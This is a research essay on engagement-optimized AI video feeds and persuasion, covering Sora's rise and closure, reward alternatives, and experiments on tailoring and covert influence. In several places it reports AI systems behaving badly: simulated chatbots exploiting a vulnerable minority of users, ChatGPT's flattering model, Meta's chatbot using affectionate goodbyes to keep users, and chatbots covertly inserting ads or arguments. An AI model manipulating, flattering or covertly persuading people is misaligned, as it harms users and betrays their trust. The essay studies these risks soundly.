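A simulation can show that training will find a weakness if one exists, but not how many people have it, because the researchers put the weakness there. Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would gain from changing users' tastes, and they note that real settings may differ. Their simulated users also adapt within ten steps, while real users may take three to six months to adapt fully to a change in a recommender, according to Stray and colleagues.

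Stray and colleagues also point out that several simulations with different designs have produced polarizing shifts in preferences, which suggests a robust effect. But such models usually assume that people come to like what they see, as does the 2026 model of co-evolving preferences. If the simulations agree because they share this assumption, their agreement is weak evidence for the effect.

Williams and colleagues answer that their result needs only a small minority of users to reward harmful behaviour. Such a minority probably exists, especially given the ChatGPT incident. But the amount of harm depends on the minority's size, and simulations in which a language model plays a gullible patient can't measure that. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the simulated behaviour was unrealistic. In the advice task, simulated users who took up a harmful habit reliably had a good experience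 and then rated the chatbot more highly.

El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). So success with a simulated audience can carry over to a real one. But the check only measured which pitch people would rather buy from, not whether the pitch misled them.

### What else a system could maximize

Stray and colleagues describe several alternatives to raw engagement. The most established is to survey users. Facebook has asked users whether individual posts were worth their time, and YouTube asks viewers to rate earlier recommendations. Only a tiny fraction of viewers answer, so companies train a model to predict everyone else's answers and use those predictions in the ranking. The predictions could also form part of a generator's reward.

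Maximizing predicted survey answers would be riskier for a generator than for a recommender. A recommender can exploit the prediction model's mistakes only if somebody has already made a video that triggers them, whereas a generator can make such videos itself, much as Meta's chatbot produced affectionate goodbyes. Stray and colleagues therefore recommend continually comparing predictions with new survey answers.

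A system could also follow preferences that people state in advance. *Compass* (2026) builds a video feed around what each person wants to see more of or avoid, and lets them revise those preferences as they reflect on what they are watching. Its study had 15 participants, so it tests a design more than it shows how the public would respond. An advantage of stated preferences is that people can choose them when they are calmer than they are while scrolling. But Stray and colleagues report that most people don't use the controls they already have. In one experiment, people were more satisfied when they had controls, even though the controls had random effects.

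Penalties on change would leave engagement in the reward but limit how far the system may shift people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) develops the idea of Carroll and colleagues into two caps, both measured against how the person's preferences would have developed under some baseline system. The first limits the total difference over a period, and the second limits the change at each step. The second cap makes sense because people have more chance to notice a slow change and object to it.

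Stray and colleagues describe another penalty, which targets the worst feeds. The system measures what proportion of each viewer's feed is unhealthy, takes the average among the viewers with the highest proportions, and subtracts it from the reward. It leaves out the other viewers because a few terrible feeds would barely affect an average that included thousands of good ones. Somebody still has to decide which videos are unhealthy in large amounts, so the penalty would work alongside classifiers rather than replace them.

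Short-horizon rewards are the simplest option, but they would rule out useful planning. A language course has to teach easy words before hard ones, and a system rewarded only for the next lesson may never prepare the student for later ones. Stray and colleagues see promise in long-horizon training for a person's well-being, if anyone can find a good enough measure of it. How far ahead a system plans matters less if it is trained to maximize something good for the viewer.

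Changing the training reward may not be enough. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026) notes that an operator can steer a generative model through its instructions and the examples in its prompt. A company could train a generator on viewers' considered preferences and then instruct it to keep them watching.

### Altman's six-month test

In *Sora 2*, a launch post for the Sora app, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, worried about people "being sucked into an RL-optimized slop feed" (RL is reinforcement learning). He promised that OpenAI would optimize for long-term satisfaction and set an unusually concrete standard for it, which was that most users, looking back over the past six months, should feel their lives were better than they would have been without Sora. He said that if they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and that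 it would discontinue the service if it couldn't fix the problem.

OpenAI announced Sora's closure in March 2026, almost exactly six months later, as the blogger Reece (2026) noticed. The company does not appear to have published any survey results, although Altman's post had mentioned periodic checks on users' mood and well-being. The reported reason was financial. According to a news article quoted in BHRRC's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, Sora had used a massive amount of computing power without the financial return to justify it. We therefore can't tell from the closure whether Sora passed or failed.

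OpenAI's promise was good because it named a date, a standard and a consequence. But the question is hard to answer well, because users would have to guess what their lives would have been like without the app, and a survey of current users would leave out people who had quit because they disliked it. OpenAI could have given some applicants access six months later than others and compared the two groups. Even then, a system could pass a test based on "the majority" while serving 98% of people well and exploiting the other 2%, which is the pattern Williams and colleagues found.

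Altman's own experience shows why a viewer's considered judgement can be worth having. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* that Altman made himself learn to use TikTok while OpenAI was developing Sora, and once scrolled for three hours on a Saturday. A system that measured watch time would have counted that session as a success, but Altman deleted the app.

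### Objections to a different reward

The alternatives use signals that are scarcer than clicks and not always more reliable. Even hearts, which take one tap, appeared on only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages. Survey answers depend on how the question is worded, and people may give answers that make them look good. Users can also abuse feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users could make a language model repeat false information to everyone. And a system trained to earn good ratings may learn to please people at the moment they rate it, as ChatGPT did.

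Asking people later doesn't fully solve this, because the system may have changed them by then. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalized models but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shapes people's wishes to fit its own objectives and then satisfies them. The woman who now worries about a financial crash may sincerely report that crash videos are the most useful part of her feed.

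Penalizing change has the opposite problem, since many changes are good. If the crash videos in the earlier example were guitar lessons, the viewer might find the first three a slog and love the rest. The arithmetic would be the same, so a penalty on changed tastes would discourage both. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes penalize harmless systems, and they don't want a recommender that tries to keep people as they are. Their comparison with a random feed is meant to allow for natural change, but few people would learn the guitar from a random feed. Choosing a better baseline would require deciding which changes are good for people, or at least which ones they would endorse if they understood how the changes came about.

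Lost revenue is another obstacle. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the penalty reduced engagement by 30%. Nobody knows what the figure would be on a real platform, but Kuaishou considered a 1.87% gain in ad revenue worth reporting, so even a loss much smaller than 30% would be hard to accept. El and Zou add that competition makes restraint harder, because the company that gives up engagement takes the loss while the public gets most of the benefit.

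Pleasing people and keeping them can go together. In Meta's chatbot data, users who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were also more likely to remain active in their second week. Builders also have their own reasons to avoid the crudest results of engagement training. *RLNVR* (2025), which describes a method for training a language model on real engagement, warns that engagement alone may teach the model to write clickbait, and adds quality and diversity to the score. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model even though test users had liked it. But flattery is easy to notice when millions of people are talking to the same chatbot. If a feed slowly made a few of its viewers more anxious, engagement would go up and the company might have no reason to look for a problem.

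## The case that the danger is overstated

The worries described so far depend on people watching a personalized generative feed, companies being able to afford to run one, and the feed affecting viewers more than TikTok or Instagram already does. All three are open to doubt. The sceptics' best evidence on demand and cost is how briefly Sora lasted, and Meta's recent results suggest that companies can still make a lot of money by getting better at choosing among existing videos.

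### Sora's rise and fall

Sora topped Apple's App Store and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. Monthly downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November 2025, according to Sacra's *Why Sora failed*. By February 2026 they had fallen by two thirds, to about 1.1 million, IBTimes UK reported, citing estimates by the analytics firm Appfigures.

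The November peak also makes demand for Sora look stronger than it was, because the Android version came out that month. iPhone downloads were already falling. Sherwood News reported nearly 2.7 million iPhone downloads up to the end of October, 1.9 million in November and 1.5 million in December, which is normally a good month for apps.

People download an app only once, so falling downloads alone don't show that its audience is leaving, but Sora's user numbers fell too. They grew to about a million, dropped to around 500,000 and never recovered, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized by The Decoder. These must be roughly daily figures, since Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI's Sora Shutdown* (2026) put Sora's monthly users at 4.7 million in March. If so, about one in nine monthly users opened the app on a given day, compared with two in three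 for Instagram, which has 2 billion daily users and about 3 billion monthly ones. The numbers come from different firms with different methods, but that can't explain such a large gap. A Gizmodo reviewer who had been hooked for a while also recalled that the thrill faded and the social side never became a daily habit.

### Making videos and watching them

It is less clear what people got tired of. In Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*, published shortly after launch, technology analyst Ben Thompson wrote that he much preferred Vibes to Sora. He cited an old rule of thumb that 90% of users only consume, 9% edit or share and 1% create, and he thought Meta had built Vibes for the 90%. He found it relaxing, partly because everything in it was openly AI-made and he could stop checking what was real. He conceded that most people disagreed with him. Fans of Sora told him that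 they did browse the feed, but were drawn mainly by making videos, often with their friends in them.

If Thompson's revised view is right, Sora's decline is mostly evidence that people tired of a creative toy. Viewers of a personalized generative feed don't have to make anything. Interest in making AI videos also outlasted Sora. Kling AI, Kuaishou's video generator, had 7.8 million monthly users in March, and its weekly audience grew 4% in the week after OpenAI's announcement, according to Bloomberg.

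Vibes is a better test of whether people will watch generated videos, and its audience was modest. It had 2 million daily users in late 2025, according to internal data that Business Insider obtained and Molla reported for Sherwood News. That was about three times Sora's audience, but only one in 1,750 of the 3.5 billion people who used Meta's apps each day. Threads, which Meta also promotes through its larger apps, had 150 million daily users. Some reviews of Vibes were also critical. *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed* (Dorn, 2025) describes a video of a breakdancing mouse with 1,000 likes and 12 comments, most of which made no sense.

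Meta reported good retention and weekly growth for Vibes. But El Universal's *Meta lanza Vibes, su nueva app de videos creados con IA* reports that people send a significant share of the clips straight to friends, so Vibes may be partly a tool for making videos to send. Estimates from outside the company are inconclusive. Dataconomy (2025) reported that the Meta AI app reached 2.7 million daily users after Vibes launched, but the firm behind the estimate could not rule out that Meta had promoted the app on Facebook and Instagram. Some of those users also presumably came for the chatbot.

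Sora and Vibes both ranked shared clips, so neither shows how people would respond to videos made for each viewer. People who believe in tailored feeds can fairly argue that tailoring was what these products lacked. But that argument is also convenient, and those who make it need to show that tailoring would turn mild curiosity into a habit.

People seem to accept AI in video when it appears in a feed they already like. Sacra's analysts argue that AI videos found their audience on Instagram and TikTok, not in Sora. In January, Meta (2026) told investors that hundreds of millions of people a day were watching videos that AI had translated into their language, and that this was increasing time spent on Instagram. People made those videos, but the dubbing adapts them to each viewer's language, and it reaches at least a hundred times as many people as Vibes did. Thompson suspected that fully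 AI-made clips might be different, and that mixing them with human-made ones could annoy people.

Low demand for generated feeds would limit how many people they could harm. This protection works best when the feed is a separate app, and much less well if a company puts generated videos into Instagram, where people haven't chosen them. Even 1% of the 3.6 billion people who now use Meta's apps daily would be 36 million people.

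### Why OpenAI closed the app

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora. It shut down the app on 26 April and set 24 September as the end date for the service that let other companies use the model, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. In a statement to Engadget, reported in *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), OpenAI cited focus and growing demand for computing, and said that Sora's researchers would work on simulating the physical world for robotics. The week before the announcement, Fidji Simo, the company's head of applications, had told staff that it was pausing "side quests" to concentrate on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*. Disney then dropped its plan to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

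The Wall Street Journal put Sora's cost at about $1 million a day, while an opinion piece, PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026), gives $15 million. Even the lower figure supports the sceptics, since it comes to $2 a day for each of 500,000 daily users. Meta's apps took $59.4 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, or about 18 cents a day per daily user. At that rate, ads would have covered less than a tenth of Sora's cost. Users in richer markets bring in more. Mark Zuckerberg put Meta's revenue from the average American user of its Muse agent at several hundred dollars a year, but that is very roughly a dollar a day, still less than Sora's cost per user.

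PetaPixel's comparison of the cost with just $1.4 million in lifetime app revenue is too harsh. That figure matches an Appfigures estimate of spending through the app, reported in ContentGrip's *OpenAI’s Sora app hits a wall after early success*, but most of Sora's revenue came from people who paid for ChatGPT subscriptions. It is unclear how many of them subscribed to use Sora.

OpenAI also had reasons to close Sora that had little to do with running costs. It faced copyright disputes and complaints about deepfakes, some staff worried that low-quality clips would damage the brand, and it was preparing for a possible stock market listing. Above all, it was short of chips and could earn more by using them for coding agents. The closure therefore shows that in spring 2026 a video app was a poor use of scarce computing power for a company without a large advertising business, though another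 company might still be able to run one at a profit.

Meta is the obvious candidate, since it already has the audience and the advertisers, but it has competing uses for its chips. In October, Meta (2026) described its Muse agent as very compute-intensive and said it wanted to serve billions of people with it. The $31.1 billion that Meta spent on capital projects in the second quarter is weak evidence of a commitment to generated feeds, because it also pays for model training, agents and services for other businesses. Meta also planned to limit free video generation in Vibes and charge for more, according to Sada El-Balad's *ميتا تطلق تطبيقا جديدا لفيديوهات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

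### The price of an audience of one

Ordinary platforms get their videos almost for free. Soon after Sora's launch, Newport pointed out in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?* that TikTok costs so much less to run than Sora that it can stay free for everyone and even pay its creators.

Kuaishou's system takes about three minutes to make an ad. Someone who watches ten-second clips for half an hour sees 180 of them, so at that rate one production line would need roughly nine hours to make them all for that viewer alone. If 10,000 people shared each clip, the production time would fall to just over three seconds per person. Production time is therefore a strong objection to generating videos for single viewers, but a weak one to generating them for interest groups.

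The objection also holds only while generating video remains expensive. Meta expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. That is a company's forecast about an agent, and video may not improve at the same rate. But if the computing needed for video did fall tenfold a year, the nine hours would drop to about five minutes in two years. High cost would therefore delay feeds made for single viewers, and in the meantime shared copies would preserve some of the value of user reports and matching.

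During such a delay, companies would probably generate videos first for advertising, where a single viewing is worth the most. Meta said in January that its video generation tools for advertisers had reached an annual revenue rate of $10 billion and that this revenue was growing nearly three times as fast as its overall ad revenue. That is about 4% of its advertising business. The figure probably includes all revenue from ads made with the tools, much of which Meta would have earned anyway, but it shows that advertisers are using them.

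### How much a larger pool can add

Even if people want AI-made video and it becomes cheap, a sceptic can argue that tailored videos would change little, because Instagram and TikTok already have so many videos that a good recommender can find one very close to what a viewer wants.

A simple model shows why this is plausible. Assume that the fit between videos and a given viewer follows a bell curve, with most videos near the average and very few fitting perfectly. The recommender picks the video with the best predicted fit. The table gives that video's typical actual fit, in standard deviations above the average. A correlation of 1 between predicted and actual fit means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are useless.

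| Videos to choose from | Perfect predictions | Correlation of 0.7 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 1 million | 4.8 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 1 billion | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

A generator is a bit like a recommender with an almost unlimited pool of videos, but it works from the same uncertain prediction of what the viewer wants. If that prediction is wrong, the system will make a video that closely matches preferences the viewer doesn't have. When the correlation between predicted and actual preferences is 0.5, going from a million videos to a billion improves the fit by 0.6. Keeping the million and raising the correlation to 0.7 improves it by 0.9.

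Meta's results also support this. Time spent on Instagram grew by a double-digit percentage in the year to the second quarter of 2026, which Meta credited largely to better recommendations. In the United States, watch time on Reels rose more than 30% in the year to the end of 2025, helped by models that use a longer history of what each person has watched. Year-on-year growth has many causes, however, and the largest single improvement to Reels ranking, which Meta measured separately, raised the number of Instagram sessions by just 0.15%. Kuaishou also gained more ad revenue from better selection than from generated videos.

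These gains support the claim that companies have cheaper ways to personalize a feed than making new videos for it. They don't quite prove the sceptic's broader claim, because if better selection can still add so much, selection had not yet captured most of what tailoring can offer.

The model also leaves out videos that no pool contains, such as one with the viewer's own face in it or one that answers a worry they typed into a chatbot last night. In practice, the pool is also smaller than the full archive of uploads, since more than half of the recommended posts in Instagram's main feed are less than a day old. For a rare hobby or a small language, there may be few uploads that recent, and a generator could add a great deal. Meta treats recommendation and generation as complementary, and told investors in October 2025 that improvements in recommendation would matter even more as the volume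 of AI-made content grew.

If engagement comes mostly from selecting videos rather than generating them, the main concern should be the feeds people already use, and a regulator would start with repetition and targeting on TikTok and Instagram. But generated videos might raise engagement by only 1% on average and still have a large effect on a few people, such as those with an unusual obsession.

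## Do tailored videos and repeated exposure change people more?

In experiments, tailoring a message to someone's personal data has usually added little to its effect. The evidence on repetition is sparser and mixed. Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot barely shifted political views, but altering a real social media feed for one week changed how people felt about their political opponents. Most of these experiments used text, so they are only indirect evidence about video feeds.

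Tailoring and repetition can occur separately, so they need separate tests.

### What personal data adds to an argument

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people took part in ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Their opponent was either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and the researchers told GPT-4 to use those facts to be more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who could not see the participant's personal data.

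| Opponent | Odds that the participant ends up agreeing more with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only GPT-4 with personal data clearly beat the human baseline, but it differed from that baseline both in being an AI and in having the data. Isolating the effect of tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the data. The original article reported the difference between the two as statistically significant. In September 2026, Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* fixed a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% advantage with the data, but the interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the experiment can't establish that personal data helped GPT-4.

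A much larger set of experiments found that personal data made AI slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. A typical version of the AI moved people's agreement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. To personalize the conversations, the researchers put a participant's initial opinion and reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations that came with personal details, or trained a separate model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that particular person. On average, personal data added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points over telling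 it to be as persuasive as possible.

The two results are compatible. The smaller experiment's wide interval easily includes a modest benefit, and the larger experiment had enough people to detect one.

Other tests of political and climate messages also found little added effect from tailoring. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that customized messages were not much more effective than a single generic message, although both changed attitudes. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) found that a climate letter in the voice of a "future child" did no better than one from a generic future person. Personal and emotional letters could make readers feel more empathy, but there was no consistent evidence that they changed behaviour.

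*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports results more favourable to tailoring. In seven small studies, ChatGPT wrote messages matched to people's psychological traits, such as personality or moral values, and these messages worked in marketing, politics and health. But the studies measured attitudes and stated intentions, and intentions are easier to change than actions.

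### How far AI gets without a profile

An AI doesn't need a profile of someone to be very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models competed with people to change British participants' opinions in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had three weeks' notice, but the AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. When participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

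These experiments compared AI with people, not tailored AI with untailored AI, but they suggest that the AI was more persuasive because it made more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and writing speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters they had coached. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

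A short video has no room for 37 claims. It also can't respond to the viewer, but a message can persuade without doing so. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a 200-word written message had about 70% of the effect of a conversation with the same model.

### Where tailoring might matter more

Even an AI without a profile learns about people during a conversation, because they tell it what they think. The comparison group in the 2025 experiments was therefore already getting some tailoring, and the 0.43 points is what a profile added on top. A video can't adjust halfway through, so a profile might help it more. (Argyle and colleagues' result counts against this, since their single generic message didn't adjust either and did nearly as well as the customized ones.)

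Length of contact could matter for a similar reason. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that making many claims may persuade people partly because each person is more likely to hear the argument they are most open to. If so, a long conversation can make up for knowing little about the person. A ten-second clip has room for perhaps one argument, so choosing the right one would matter more. This might also help explain the high estimate in the GPT-4 debates, where GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage. But the interval is so wide that the estimate may be high just by chance.

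The kind of data also matters, because six demographic facts are a poor guide to what will persuade a particular person. Kuaishou's system uses a record of what each person has watched, clicked and bought. None of the experiments above gave an AI comparable data, so a null result for demographics doesn't rule out an effect of viewing history.

Finally, most of the experiments measured opinions on public policy. People can hold a political view for years and defend it against any message, however well tailored, but they may have no settled view about which nappies to buy. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour, but it also notes that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated.

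### Pictures, video and advertising

Few studies have tested tailored images. *PVP* (2025), a dataset of persuasive images and people's ratings of them, shows that viewers' psychological characteristics significantly affect how persuasive they find an image. Tailoring can only work if viewers differ in this way. But an image that someone rates as persuasive may not change what they do.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) tested complete ads with pictures and text. Participants saw an AI-made ad and a human-made ad side by side and chose which they preferred. This shows how well AI makes ads, but it doesn't compare an ad tailored to the participant with a generic ad from the same AI. Participants may also prefer an ad without buying the product.

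The WhatsApp experiment described earlier is closer to a personalized generative feed. Its personalized AI videos had a click rate 6.5 percentage points higher than a generic video's, a much bigger gain than tailoring gave political arguments. Tailoring may be better at getting attention than at changing minds, but clicking also takes a customer almost no effort.

At least one small experiment has tested covert advertising by chatbots. *Has a chatbot slipped an ad into its response*, an Inside Retail article by the computer scientists who ran the experiment, says 179 people did everyday tasks with one of three chatbots. One was ordinary, one worked undisclosed product suggestions into its replies, and one labelled its suggestions as sponsored. The suggestions were based on the conversation and influenced people's choices. Half of the people who got labelled ads said they hadn't noticed any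 advertising. Many users also preferred the replies with ads, even though the ads made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse at many tasks. The researchers didn't test untailored ads, so the experiment supports worries about covert ads more than worries about tailored ones.

A system could also respond to signals people don't know they are giving. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), 24 people in virtual-reality headsets argued with a chatbot that could use their heart rate and pupil size. The researchers told participants this only before the third of four conversations. The study shows such a system is feasible, but 24 people are far too few to measure an effect as small as most of those above.

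### Eight weeks of covert argument

Even if tailoring adds little to one message, a feed could deliver thousands of them. The best test of slow, covert persuasion is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- One group had a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
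- Another had an unmodified chatbot.
- The last group had the unmodified chatbot and then a single openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

This is strong evidence against the idea that hidden influence must build up to a large effect if it continues long enough. The experiment was randomized and preregistered (the researchers committed to their plan in advance), and it lasted weeks, whereas most persuasion experiments last minutes. But it can't rule out a modest effect. With three groups of equal size, a simple comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations, though adjusting for people's earlier views would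 narrow it. With the unadjusted margin, the true effect of covert argument could be zero, or about a third of the effect of the open conversation.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force people into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that the large effects found in studies have not carried over to the real world.

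That reasoning applies less well to a feed. The covert chatbot had to wait for somebody to bring up an economic policy, which many people may rarely do. A feed picks the subject, so it could show a viewer ten videos about the policy in a day. It also doesn't have to hide its arguments, because a viewer may happily watch an openly one-sided video if it is entertaining. But the viewer can swipe away after a second, and few videos will hold attention the way a conversation does.

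The chatbot also argued against what people believed, whereas a feed trained on engagement is more likely to show them what they already like. Some evidence suggests that agreeing with people changes them less. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI used personalized conversations to try to strengthen or weaken participants' views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could make people more confident. If videos work the same way, a feed that agrees with its viewers' politics may entrench them less than critics fear. This result provides little evidence about worries or cravings, which may grow when a feed encourages them.

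An average can also hide a few large changes. A shift of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question could mean that one person in a hundred changed their answer and nobody else did. The average would hardly change if a system affected as few people as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulations, which exploited only 2% of its users. So far, experiments on people have not found an especially persuadable group. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's advantage over human persuaders ranged only from about 3 to 9 points across 49 demographic, political and psychological groups. But those groups were broad, so a large effect on somebody with an unusual obsession would hardly change the average for any of them.

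### How much of an effect lasts

Whether the effects of repeated exposure add up depends partly on how quickly each one fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 paper, 2,782 participants rated the same issues again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations, tested with a new decision after about four and a half months, was also no longer detectable.

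If the effects of repeated exposure simply add up, fading limits how far they can move a person. Suppose someone gets one dose of persuasion a week, each dose moves them by 1 point, and 40% of any effect survives a month, which is about 80% a week. After eight doses, they have moved 4.1 points. With further doses, the total levels off at about 4.9, because by then a week's fading cancels out each new dose. Under the same assumptions, a total shift of 1 point after eight weeks, as in the covert experiment, would need only about a quarter of a point a week.

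The effect didn't fade at a constant rate. About 14% of the AI's effect remained after ten months, but almost nothing would have been left if only 40% had survived each month. Part of the change seems to last, so repeated exposure could add to it. But a second video on a subject may do less than the first, because the viewer has already heard the argument. The experiments measured how the effect of one conversation fades, so they don't show how the effects of a hundred short videos combine.

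### What happens when a real feed changes

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that changed the existing X feeds of 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 election campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed, and a language model scored each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as contempt for the other party or support for political violence. A post counted as hostile if it contained at least four of the eight. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

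After three days with no changes, the extension began to alter some people's feeds. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far enough down the feed to cut exposure by 91% compared with a control group. In the other, with 529 people, it added an average of 11 hostile posts a day. After a week, participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party, from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each shift equals about three years of change in American polarization.

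In surveys inside the feed, showing people fewer hostile posts also lowered their reported anger by about 5 points and sadness by about 4 points on a 100-point scale, and showing them more raised both by similar amounts. These differences did not appear in the final survey, which asked about the whole week. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

This experiment is the best evidence that the mix of a feed can change people even if they don't notice, and it supports the critics' claim that moderation has to consider more than single items. But the effects are small, and the confidence intervals run from almost nothing to more than 4 points. The effect also didn't clearly depend on how many hostile posts were added or removed. Removing nearly all of them had about as much effect as adding 11 a day, which is hard to explain if each post does a fixed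 amount of harm. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order either, because moving posts up or down mattered mainly by changing how many of them people saw.

Larger changes to feeds have sometimes had smaller effects. During the 2020 American election, experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no evidence that a chronological feed, or a change in how much people saw from like-minded sources, affected polarization or political attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues think such changes are too diffuse. A chronological feed alters thousands of posts, most of them unrelated to politics, whereas their experiment changed only the posts they expected to cause hostility. If they are right, a platform could run a large test of its ranking system, find no average effect, and still be showing people a harmful mix of videos on one subject.

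### Body image and self-harm

The evidence is weakest on the most worrying question, how dieting videos affect people with eating disorders. The TikTok data described earlier don't show this effect. People who are getting worse may linger on such videos, so the illness could be shaping the feed as well as the other way round.

Short experiments have found harm from a single sitting. In a 2024 experiment by Blackburn and Hogg, 273 young women watched several minutes of either pro-anorexia or neutral TikTok clips. Body satisfaction fell more among those who saw the pro-anorexia clips. But a single sitting can't show whether the effect grows, fades or levels off when people watch similar clips for weeks.

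In a longer experiment, Thai and colleagues (2023) had half of 220 students with symptoms of anxiety or depression limit social media to about an hour a day for three weeks. Those students came to feel better about their appearance and weight than the students who carried on as usual. This is good evidence that heavy use was doing some harm. It doesn't show which videos were responsible, because the students cut down on everything from fitness clips to messages from friends, and they may also have slept more.

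Researchers mostly have to study the effects of self-harm content through surveys, because it would be unethical to show people more of it. Arendt, Scherr and Romer (2019) surveyed 729 young American adults twice, a month apart. Those who had seen self-harm on Instagram by the first survey were more likely to report self-harm and suicidal thoughts at the second. That order makes it more plausible that the posts contributed, but people who were already struggling may also have been more likely to see them.

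### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment has randomly assigned people to a feed generated for them and followed them for weeks. Kuaishou has tested generated videos on real viewers, but it reported clicks and revenue. Xu and colleagues used an AI model instead of people to score their evolving ads. Everything above is therefore indirect evidence about personalized generative feeds.

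A good experiment would separate tailoring from accumulation and generation from selection. Four groups could do this over eight weeks:

| Group | What each person watches |
|---|---|
| Own feed | Videos generated from their own viewing history |
| Swapped feed | The exact sequence generated for another participant |
| Spaced feed | Videos generated for them, with a daily limit on any one subject |
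| Selected feed | Existing videos that a good recommender chooses for them |

The swapped feed would be the most informative comparison. If every sequence in the first group also went to one stranger in the second, both groups would get the same videos in the same order, so any difference in outcomes would have to come from the match between video and viewer. The spaced feed would test whether effects build up with repeated exposure, and the selected feed would test whether generating videos adds anything to selecting existing ones, as TikTok already does. People would probably get bored with a stranger's feed and watch less of it, so the researchers would need to agree on a daily viewing time and include people who quit in the results.

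The outcomes should include mood, sleep, body satisfaction, spending and opinions on a few subjects that the feed is likely to cover. Researchers would measure them before the experiment, weekly during it, and again some months after it ended. They should also ask people whether they are glad of any change, since some changes, such as taking up the guitar, may be welcome. They should count how many people got much worse, because an average could hide them.

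A study needs more people to detect a smaller effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 120 people per group if the shift were 0.36 standard deviations, as in the single open conversation. Detecting a shift of 0.1 would take about 1,600 per group, and detecting one of 0.034, as in the covert experiment, would take about 13,600. Detecting a rise in serious deterioration from 1% of people to 2% would take about 2,300 per group.

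Generating the videos would be expensive but possible. If each person watched 180 short clips a day and one in ten were generated, a group of 1,600 people would need about 29,000 new clips a day. At Kuaishou's speed, that would keep 60 production lines running around the clock. Researchers might not need a platform's permission. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to insert posts into people's feeds, although it worked only on the web version of X.

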